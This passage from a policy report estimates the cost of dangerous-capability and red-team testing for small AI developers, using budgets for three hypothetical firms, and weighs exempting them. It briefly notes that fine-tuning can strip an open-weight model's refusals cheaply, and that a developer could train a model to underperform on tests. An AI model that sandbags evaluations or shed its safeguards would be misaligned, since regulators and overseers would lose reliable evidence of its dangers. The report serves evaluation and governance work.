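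## Can cheaper methods and shared services do the job?

A small firm can use cheaper methods to find out whether its model needs closer study, and a firm that adds little to someone else's model may need nothing more. These methods can't show that a capable model is safe. The largest savings are on question sets, which were already the cheapest tests to run. Savings are much smaller on tests of long tasks, such as hacking into a network.

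### Asking fewer questions

Many benchmark questions give testers the same information. Suppose every earlier model answered questions 12, 40, 77 and 95 either all correctly or all incorrectly. Testers can then ask a new model only question 12 and count the answer four times. Real questions don't group this neatly, but the method works well. *tinyBenchmarks*, published in 2024, cut MMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam-style questions, to 100 and still estimated a model's full score with an average error of under 2%. Hugging Face describes a 100- to 200-fold cut in the computing needed for HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, that left the ranking of models almost unchanged.

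Careful selection of questions may not be necessary. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods for predicting full benchmark scores on 19 benchmarks, allowing each method at most 50 questions per new model. One of the best was a simple method that picks questions at random, then uses earlier models' results to learn how a score on those questions predicts the full score. It cut the average error by 37% compared with just reporting the score on the random sample.

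The predictions became much worse when the new model was better than all the models used to make them. A firm behind the frontier has an advantage because stronger models have usually taken the same tests already. But Zhang and colleagues found that the methods work best on models similar to earlier ones. Firm B fine-tunes an open-weight model, and if it did so on virology data, the result could differ from earlier models in the subject that matters.

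Firms can also skip whole benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that five scores could predict the rest of a model's public scores with a median error of about 4 points. Firm C could use this method to decide which general benchmarks to pay for. The method would be a poor way to look for a specific danger, because a model with special training on pathogens might have ordinary scores in mathematics and coding.

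### Why agent tests shrink less

An agent benchmark may have only 50 tasks, each requiring a long and expensive run. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, proposes keeping only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that everyone or no one solves do little to separate good agents from bad ones. This removed 44–70% of the tasks, which Hugging Face puts at a saving of 2 to 3.5 times. Testing one agent on the study's seven Princeton leaderboard benchmarks typically costs about $800, and the method would save about $450 of that. But someone must first run five to ten agents on the full set, so the method is useless to a firm with private tasks and a single model.

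The shortened tests ranked agents well but predicted their scores badly. In the best results for each type of comparison, the correlation between predicted and true rankings stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. A similar measure for the scores themselves fell from 0.90 to as low as 0.54.

A ranking is enough for a customer choosing between agents, but a safety decision depends on whether a model exceeds a fixed level of ability. Suppose Firm C considers its model dangerous if it can solve 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and a short test ranks the model 15th out of 20. If all 20 models can solve more than 30%, Firm C's model is dangerous by the firm's standard despite its low rank. Ndzomga advises against using the filter to make claims about absolute capability.

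The filter also removes the hardest tasks, which often matter most in a dangerous-capability test. It would probably have dropped the AI Security Institute's 32-step cyber range, which the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed in one of ten attempts. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that frontier testing should find the upper limit of what agents can do, and that benchmarks are poorly suited to early warning.

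Testers can also make each task simpler. PaperBench has a cheaper version in which the agent writes code but nobody runs it. According to Hugging Face, this cuts the cost of running the agent by half and the cost of grading by 85%. Similarly, testers could ask an agent to plan a hacking attack but not carry it out. This would miss the difference between planning and doing, which was large in the two biology experiments CSIS described.

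### Free software and ready-made tasks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) writes its tests in Inspect, its own open-source framework. Inspect handles prompts, long conversations, scaffolds and marking by a second model. Firm B could run Inspect on its own machines instead of building these features itself. HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness are two other free frameworks.

Firms need to use the same software throughout a comparison. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older open-weight model that scored 63.7 on MMLU with one framework and 48.8 with another. If Firm B compared its result with a published score from different software, it could mistake a gap of this size, caused by the software, for a change in ability.

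Free test tasks are less useful than free software. Public task sets tend to leave out the most sensitive steps, because AISI keeps its cyber tasks private and a responsible biologist wouldn't publish a detailed test of how to make a pathogen. Models may also have seen the public questions in training, which would raise their scores and cause false alarms.

### Using one model to attack another

Automated red-teaming replaces some of the people who try to make a model misbehave. Bloom, a free tool from 2025, works in four stages. First, a tester describes the behaviour to look for, and a model works out how it might appear. Second, the model invents scenarios. Third, it plays the user and simulates any tools. Finally, a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) write in *Bloom* that they designed and produced tests for four behaviours in a few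 days.

Petri, a related tool, looks more broadly for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic, which developed Petri, says AISI used an early version to build evaluations. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to stop models from noticing that they are being tested. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). Anthropic says an add-on called Dish runs the tests with a product's real instructions and scaffold. Dish would suit Firm A, whose product is mostly what it has built around another company's model.

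Several research teams have compared automated judges with people:

| Work | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 40 conversations scored by people and by Claude Opus 4.1 | Correlation of 0.86 |
| *SynChain* (2026) | 100 records of attacks on AI agents | Agreement on 96; the judge wrongly counted four as successes and missed none |
| *RedTWIZ* (2025) | Attacks on five AI systems in a tournament | An automated tool counted more successes than people did, including some against a system where people found none |

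Automated judges therefore seem more likely to raise false alarms than to miss a successful attack. False alarms waste staff time but are the safer mistake. People should still read some of the conversations that the judge marked as safe, since these three comparisons cover few kinds of attack.

A weak attacker is a more serious problem, because the judge can only score what the attacker brings out. Gupta and colleagues gave models odd traits and tried different attackers. One trait raised the score by only about 1 point when GPT-5 was the attacker, compared with about 6 points with the other attackers. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 runs, in which Gemini Flash-Lite fully broke into the target in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%. But GPT-4o-mini took 98 different routes in 100 runs, so it might find more of a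 product's weaknesses. A firm would benefit from using at least two attackers and running each many times.

Bloom and Petri mainly measure how a model tends to behave. If Firm B's model agrees to help with a virus in 30 of 100 conversations, an expert still has to judge whether the help would work.

### Cheap tests first, expensive tests if needed

Staged testing can save a lot of money. Suppose 100 small developers each have a model to test, a light test costs $5,000 and a full one costs $200,000. Giving every model the full test would cost $20 million. If every model gets the light test and ten then need the full one, the total falls to $2.5 million.

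Suppose that ten of the 100 models are dangerous and the light test flags nine of them, along with one harmless model. The tenth dangerous model goes on sale with a reassuring report. Lowering the score that triggers a full test might catch it, but if 30 models then needed the full test, the total cost would rise to $6.5 million.

A failed attempt is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model's true success rate on a task is p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with n failures:

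(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is slightly too high when n is small, so the table uses the exact figures. The costs are for AISI's cyber range at $85 an attempt.

| Attempts, all failed | True success rate could still be | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $850 |
| 30 | 10% | $2,550 |
| 100 | 3% | $8,500 |
| 300 | 1% | $25,500 |

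Even 100 failed attempts by a tester may not be reassuring. If the true success rate is 3% per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and pays no more than the tester did.

The same arithmetic applies to automated judges. *SynChain*'s judge caught every successful attack that people confirmed, but the agreement figures imply there were only 32 or 64. The judge could still miss about 9% of successful attacks if there were 32, or about 5% if there were 64.

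The rule holds only if the attempts are independent and the test works. If a bug in the scaffold stops the model from opening a file, 300 failures are not evidence about its ability. Testers can check for such bugs by first running a stronger model through the same set-up. If the stronger model fails, they should look for a fault before trusting the results.

Small firms also need a different trigger for heavier tests from the one AISI uses. AISI moves to heavier tests when light ones suggest that a model is more capable in a dangerous area than the best earlier models. A model from a firm behind the frontier would rarely meet that condition, even if it were dangerous. Such a firm should instead start heavier tests at a fixed level of ability, chosen in advance and set well below the level that experts consider dangerous.

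Staging can reduce how often Firm C runs full tests, but it can't replace the full test before release. The European Commission's Code of Practice lets the firm choose when to run the lighter tests, such as after a certain amount of training or when the model gets new tools.

### Sharing results

Testers often pay for results that someone else already has. Every Eval Ever, a free public database, is meant to prevent this by storing results in a common format. Each record can include who ran the test, how they accessed the model, their settings and scoring method, and sometimes every individual answer. Software automatically converts results from Inspect, HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness into this format.

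The database covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that reproducing its results would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Researchers have used it to study which benchmarks have become too easy, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried their prediction method on it. Anyone can contribute to it, so a small firm can add to it as well as use it.

Many records lack the details needed to reuse them safely. The service or software that ran the model is missing or unknown in 98% of them, although the same model can behave differently on different services. Coverage is also uneven, as five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems. Firm A will probably find its supplier's model in the records. Firm B may find results for the model it downloaded, but has to test its own version itself.

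Testers can also use earlier models' stored answers to reduce the number of questions a new model has to answer (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026, *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*). But publicly sharing answers on dangerous subjects would give attackers the best ones too, so firms would need a database with controlled access.

### Sharing testers and public services

Brundage and colleagues want consortia of evaluators, and they want auditors to depend less on payment from the companies they audit. Small firms could apply both ideas by setting up a joint fund to employ testers. The four-person team would cost Firm B about £395,000 a year, but if ten firms shared it, each would pay about £39,500. Each firm would get about five weeks of the team's time a year, enough for one careful test but not for an update every two months. The Code of Practice encourages developers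 to share test methods and infrastructure, but there is no sign yet of a joint team for small AI firms.

Public help is mostly free but hard to get for this purpose:

| Help | Who uses it | Can a small firm get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by AISI | Leading developers | Unlikely, because AISI concentrates on models that may match or beat the best available |
| Work bought by the EU AI Office | The AI Office | Not directly; Firm C could ask for support if it signed the Code |
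| Free time at EU AI factories | Start-ups, other small firms and researchers | Yes, by application, but a centre may refuse to host hacking tests |
| Singapore's assurance scheme | Firms with finished AI products | Yes, for product testing |
| Research grants | Research projects, such as the 153-person biology trial | Perhaps, for research that others can use |

The AI Office's contractors could help small firms most, since a private copy of their tests would save Firm C months of work. Firms A and B cannot get this help through the Code's safety chapter, which is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

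### What three small firms might spend

These budgets are illustrations, and a real firm should replace the assumptions with its own quotes:

- £1 is worth $1.30 and €1 is worth $1.15.
- An employee costs $2,500 a week, roughly the cost of a tester on £85,000 with a pension.
- A question costs 30 cents, the January 2025 price. An attempt at a short hacking task costs $10, AISI's average.
- An automated red-team conversation costs $2 for all the models involved, and an outside specialist costs $1,500 a day. Both figures are guesses.
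- An outside evaluation costs a tenth of the AI Office's contract for the same danger. For chemical and biological risks, that is about $207,000.
- The software is free, and Firms A and B use public tasks.

#### Firm A: test what the product adds

Suppose Firm A has 12 staff, can reach its model only through an API, and sells a product that can read a customer's files, run code and send emails. The model's supplier should already have tested the model, so Firm A should concentrate on the tools, data and permissions it has added.

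| Order | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the supplier's test results and terms of use; list the product's tools, data and permissions and remove any it doesn't need (one week) | $2,500 |
| 2 | Run 300 automated red-team conversations with the finished product | $600 |
| 3 | Try 20 short hacking tasks, five times each, with the plain model and then with the product | $2,000 |
| 4 | Read the results and fix problems (one week) | $2,500 |
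| | Total | $7,600 |

Removing permissions comes first because it costs almost nothing and may make some tests unnecessary. If the product can't run code or reach a network, Firm A can skip the third step. Firm A also needs to check that its supplier allows these tests, since automated attacks could get its account suspended.

With 100 attempts on each side, the hacking comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 13 percentage points or more if the success rate is near 30%. Firm A should stop the launch if the product does clearly better than the plain model, or if it accesses data it has no permission to use. The firm should then tell the supplier and hire a security specialist for five days, which would cost $7,500.

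Firm A can skip biology tests because the supplier's refusals would distort the results. If the product adds laboratory procedures or protein design tools, the firm should speak to a biosecurity specialist before building further.

#### Firm B: compare the new model with the old one

Firm B has 30 staff and the parameters of its model, so it can test the original and the fine-tuned version side by side. The comparison measures what the firm has changed. It does not show that the original was safe, but anyone can already download the original.

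| Order | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the training data for biology and hacking material, and set up the tests on an isolated network (four weeks) | $10,000 |
| 2 | Ask both models 1,000 biology and 1,000 security questions | $1,200 |
| 3 | Give both models 30 short hacking tasks, five times each | $3,000 |
| 4 | Run 200 automated red-team conversations with each model | $800 |
| | Total | $15,000 |

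Later rounds would cost about $5,000 each, because Firm B could reuse the original model's results and would need only a week of staff time. With an update every two months, the first year would cost $40,000, compared with $216,000 in computing alone for the full programme.

With 1,000 questions on each subject, a difference of 5 points is probably real. Firm B should call in a specialist if the new model gains that much in biology or security, or solves several hacking tasks that the original never solved. If the firm has deliberately removed refusals or trained the model on virology, it should go straight to a virologist, who could judge whether the model needs a full evaluation and would charge $7,500 for five days. A firm that can't afford the $207,000 full evaluation could remove the virology data and retrain the model for about $730 in computing.

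#### Firm C: plan for the full programme

Firm C has 200 staff and is close to the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. This budget assumes that its model has systemic risk, that the firm must test for all four dangers in the Code, and that the $36,000 computing estimate applies to each danger.

| Order | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employ four testers for a year | $520,000 |
| 2 | Set up and monitor a secure test environment (a guess) | $50,000 |
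| 3 | Run light tests at four points during training, each with 2,000 questions and 350 hacking attempts | $16,400 |
| 4 | Run general benchmarks, for use in contesting the systemic-risk label | $4,400 |
| 5 | Run full internal tests for four dangers | $144,000 |
| 6 | Pay outside evaluators for four dangers | $782,000 |
| | Total | About $1.5 million |

This is about 9% of the $17 million that Firm C spent on computing to train its model. More than half of the testing cost pays for outside evaluators, so the firm could save most by showing that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one for some of the dangers. The firm should start looking for evaluators during training, because waiting for the final results could delay the release by months.

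Firm C should pause the release if a score comes within its safety margin of a dangerous level. For biology, the next step would be expert red-teaming. If the experts think the model could help a novice in a laboratory, only a trial with human participants would measure how much it helps. The participants' wages alone could come to $450,000. A firm that can't pay for the trial would have to strengthen its safeguards and test them again, or keep the model off the market.

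## Should small developers be exempt from testing?

Small developers seem to publish very few dangerous-capability tests. No public survey appears to sort developers by headcount or revenue, so the best evidence comes from surveys of the kinds of models small teams often build.

The clearest figures are for biology. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including frontier language models and tools that design proteins or predict how easily a virus spreads. Only 2.3% of the models came with a reported test of whether they could do something dangerous. Frontier language models accounted for 68% of those tests. Of the more than 1,100 other models, about nine had a reported test and 1.4% had safeguards.

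Epoch AI used language models to extract most of this information from published papers, so it may have missed some tests. Universities built most of the models surveyed, and Epoch AI knows little about what biotech companies develop in-house. The survey is therefore better evidence about academic laboratories than about start-ups.

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. A model card is the page on which a developer describes its model. They found a term related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in 256 of the cards, but the term could appear in a general warning even if the developer had not tested for those risks. They also found that safety sections often consisted of broad disclaimers with no method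 or results.

Companies that build on other people's models, as Firm A does, also publish little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents and found no published internal safety results for 25 and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself. The index favours products from prominent or highly valued companies, so a 12-person firm may well publish less.

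### Does cost explain the gaps?

Some very rich developers publish just as little. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies had published about their leading models by late 2025.

| Developer | Biological and chemical tests | Cyber tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Detailed account | Detailed account |
| xAI | Scores on public benchmarks | Scores on public benchmarks |
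| Meta | Says it tested, without giving methods | Brief account of scope and methods |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | None | None |

Alibaba and Meta could easily have paid for a full programme. A minimum effort costs little. xAI, for example, used public question sets and ran its cyber tests in Inspect, the AI Security Institute's free software.

The same is true of open-weight models. For *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most popular model families of 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after someone had tampered with it. The nine that did not included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may have run tests without mentioning them.

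Safety frameworks, in which companies explain how they will manage severe risks, cost much less to write than tests cost to run, but they are weak too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. These scores measure written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gave four of nine companies an F for risk assessment, and none got higher than a C+. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed the index overall.

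Cost may still stop a small laboratory from testing, but the richer companies' record suggests other reasons. A developer that publishes a worrying result may attract regulators' attention or lose customers, and until recently no law required it to test. Some developers also had no suitable test to run. As late as October 2025, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reported that biological models had no evaluation framework comparable to those for language models. Free computing or a cheaper evaluator would therefore probably not be enough to get most small developers to test their models and publish the results.

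### The case for an exemption

Supporters of an exemption argue that severe risk is concentrated in the most capable models. The 153-person laboratory trial gives them some support, because even frontier models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on novices' success, and a weaker model would probably have helped less. The trial doesn't settle the matter, because its estimate had a wide range and models have improved much since. But virologists who can test AI models are scarce, and testing weak models leaves them less time to test strong ones.

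Fixed costs are a second reason. The $1.5 million programme estimated earlier for Firm C is about 6.5% of its €20 million turnover. A company with €10 billion in turnover would pay 0.013% for the same work, and only 0.13% even if it tested ten times as thoroughly.

It is harder to show that these costs entrench large companies, and no study appears to measure the effect. The market is certainly concentrated, since nearly all 30 agents in the AI Agent Index rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Staufer and colleagues warn that a price rise, an outage or a decline in safety at one supplier could affect many products at once. If testing costs led Firm C to give up its own model and rent one of these, that dependence would increase. However, the market was already this concentrated at the end of 2025, months before the EU could enforce its testing duties. Firm C's $17 million computing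 bill for training is also a much larger barrier than its testing bill.

The argument about duplicate tests has better evidence. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). If a small firm released a general model of similar strength, another month of biology tests would probably teach regulators very little. Despite the similar scores, OpenAI concluded in its report that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities.

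### The case against

#### Small models and cheap attacks

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) makes the fullest argument that compute thresholds miss dangerous models. Puri, who works at the American research organisation RAND, studied models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

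Puri first collected scores for more than 5,000 open models and averaged each model's results on six benchmarks. The model size needed to average 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year. The best model averaged 52%, so models of middling ability had become much easier to run.

Puri then estimated how much computing an attacker would need for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. Puri started from real cases, such as a network of automated accounts that posted about Brexit, and broke each campaign into the posts, emails, images and voice clips an attacker would have to generate. Puri measured the computing for each item on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and ran repeated simulations that varied the uncertain quantities, such as the length of a fake voicemail. For every campaign, a single V100 or a high-end Apple chip could supply the computing for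 much of the estimated range. Ten V100s, available second-hand for thousands of dollars, would be enough for even the highest estimates.

The simulation shows that an attacker could afford to run these models, but not that the attack would work. Puri accepts that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough, but cites an experiment in which an open model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. The harms are also mostly fraud and manipulation, which are very different from helping someone make a virus. Small models can come from large developers, too. Puri's main example of small models improving is Meta's Llama family.

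Tighter limits on computing would not solve the problem, because a limit strict enough to stop fraudsters would also stop scientists. Puri found that common business and academic work, such as predicting protein structures or transcribing calls, uses more computing than any of the simulated campaigns. The computing used for one biomedical experiment could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content.

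#### Specialised biology models

Biology models are a stronger reason to test small developers, because the possible harm is far greater. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading tools and rated 13 of them "Red", their category for high concern (RAND, *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*). Several had capabilities such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) imply that eight of the 13 were fully open source.

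Compute is a poor guide to this danger. The biology models for which Epoch AI could find figures had used between 10^17 and 10^24 FLOP, so even the largest were at a tenth of the EU's threshold. Epoch AI thinks the quality and availability of data limit these models more than compute does. Bigger, more general models also aren't always better. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites a study in which specialised models beat general DNA models at predicting how active genes are.

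An exemption for small firms would change little for most of these models, because universities built them and the EU's rules for general-purpose models don't cover narrow tools. The exemption would matter if lawmakers extended testing duties to biological tools. A ten-person biotech firm would then be exempt from testing a tool rated Red, even though a large company might have to test a harmless chatbot.

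#### Open models and missing safeguards

Small firms can also start from open-weight models close to the frontier. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the best closed models only about four months ahead of the best open-weight ones. SecureBio also found that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the test prompts on dangerous biology.

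Fine-tuning can remove the remaining refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken them. The developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Firm B could therefore release a near-frontier model without refusals after spending $730 on computing, if someone else had paid to train it.

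Some people go further and fine-tune open-weight models specifically for malicious tasks. Casper and colleagues cite examples and report that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

These cases show that someone who wants to cause harm doesn't need the best model, but they are weak evidence against exempting small developers. The original models may have come from large companies, and a duty to test would hardly have stopped people who altered a model to misuse it.

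### How each side answers the other

Supporters of an exemption can reply that if anyone can download a stronger open model, an attacker has no reason to use Firm B's weaker one, so testing it protects nobody. This is probably true of most small developers' models. But Firm B has to know that its model is weaker in the dangerous field, which requires at least a light test.

The argument that testing small developers' models would duplicate earlier tests has the same weakness, because it relies on test results. Regulators know that several open-weight models had similar biology scores in 2025 because somebody tested all of them. A small firm's model may score differently if the firm trains it on virology papers.

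Whether light tests are worth requiring depends partly on how many firms would have to run them. If 1,000 firms like Firm B each spent $15,000 on the first round estimated earlier, the total would be $15 million. If the only benefit were preventing a $1 billion disaster, the tests would pay for themselves if they lowered the combined chance of one across all the firms by at least 1.5 percentage points. Full tests at $200,000 each would have to lower it by 20 points. A pandemic could cost far more than $1 billion, which would justify testing for a much smaller reduction. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the reduction, so people can reasonably disagree about whether the tests are worth requiring.

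Supporters of an exemption can reply to Puri that the models in the simulations are already public, and that better checks by banks would do more against voice-cloning fraud than a test by the next small developer. This argument is strong for fraud, where the attacker has many models to choose from. It is much weaker for a biology tool that can do something no public tool can, because its developer can still choose not to release it.

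There is a good case for exempting most small developers from the full testing programme, but headcount is a poor way to decide which ones, because it is a weak guide to what a model can do.

### Alternatives to a size exemption

#### Triggers based on capability or subject

Lawmakers could require every developer to run a short set of light tests, and require more testing only for models that score above a fixed level. Firm B would pay for the light tests each time, but would need a virologist only if its model did well in biology. Puri supports judging models by what they can do, but warns that good tests need expertise and quickly go out of date. A dishonest developer could also train its model to do badly on the tests. This approach makes most sense if light tests reliably predict the results of heavier ones, and the AI Security Institute still considers that an open question.

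The trigger for testing could instead depend on a model's subject area. A US executive order, since rescinded, set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Peppin et al., 2025). Even a much lower threshold would miss some biological tools, because many need very little computing.

It would be better to base exemptions on what the tool does. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund the novice trial, focuses on tools that help people design or engineer biological material, especially when an AI agent operates them. Many tools for classification and quality control fall outside its main concern. RAND assessed 57 leading tools and rated 29 of them neither Red nor "Amber", the rating that calls for a case-by-case follow-up. A rule based on those ratings would exempt about half of even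 the leading tools.

RAND is also planning a calculator that estimates a model's risk from the features and release plans its developer enters. A small laboratory could use it without hiring anyone, although RAND says it will not serve as a safety certificate.

Rules based on subject work best when a few recognisable kinds of tool pose most of the danger. That seems more likely in biology than in cybersecurity, where the skills that help an attacker find a flaw also help a defender fix it. Such rules also hinder scientific research. A RAND researcher quoted in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) suggests tiered access, which would still let legitimate scientists get the data most open to misuse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also recommends tiered access to models as one of its safeguards.

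#### Duties on the original developer

When a small firm only adapts a model, the original developer may be better placed to test it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that anyone releasing an open-weight model should consider the whole range of versions others might make from it. Before release, the original developer would fine-tune the model for harmful purposes, as an attacker might, and measure the result. The small firm would then know roughly how dangerous its version could become.

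The saving could be large where many developers share one base model. Epoch AI found 58 biology models built on ESM-2, a protein model. If a full test of ESM-2 cost $200,000, that would be about $3,400 per model. But only about one in five of the models in the survey started from another model, so requiring original developers to test would not help the developers of most of the others. The requirement would suit AI agents better, since nearly all those in Staufer and colleagues' index use three families of models. Firms like Firm A would still need to test what their own tools and instructions add.

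Worst-case testing is also difficult. Attackers can vary the training data, the length of training and many other settings, and Casper and colleagues report that researchers don't yet know which variations a tester can safely skip. The original developer also could not have anticipated Firm B's virology data if that data did not exist at the time of testing. The developer's results would be most useful for small changes made soon after release. If the original developer is also a firm of 200 people, this approach moves the cost of testing from one small firm to another.

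#### Publicly paid testing

Governments could pay for the tests themselves. Britain already does this for leading models, which its AI Security Institute has tested since November 2023, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A similar service for small developers need not be expensive. Testing 200 models at $15,000 each would cost $3 million. If 20 of them also needed a full outside evaluation in biology at $207,000 each, the total would be about $7.1 million, or 9% of the institute's £60 million annual budget.

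Public funding for testing makes the most sense for dangers that a firm's customers have little reason to care about, such as biological attacks. It also deals with the fixed-cost problem, because a start-up would no longer pay the same bill as Google. But taxpayers would be helping companies bring products to market, and some of those companies have hundreds of millions of euros from investors. A government could charge those companies the full price and still test university models for free.

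Finding staff would be harder than finding the money. At four weeks of work per model, the light tests alone would take about 17 people working all year, equal to two-thirds of METR's technical staff.
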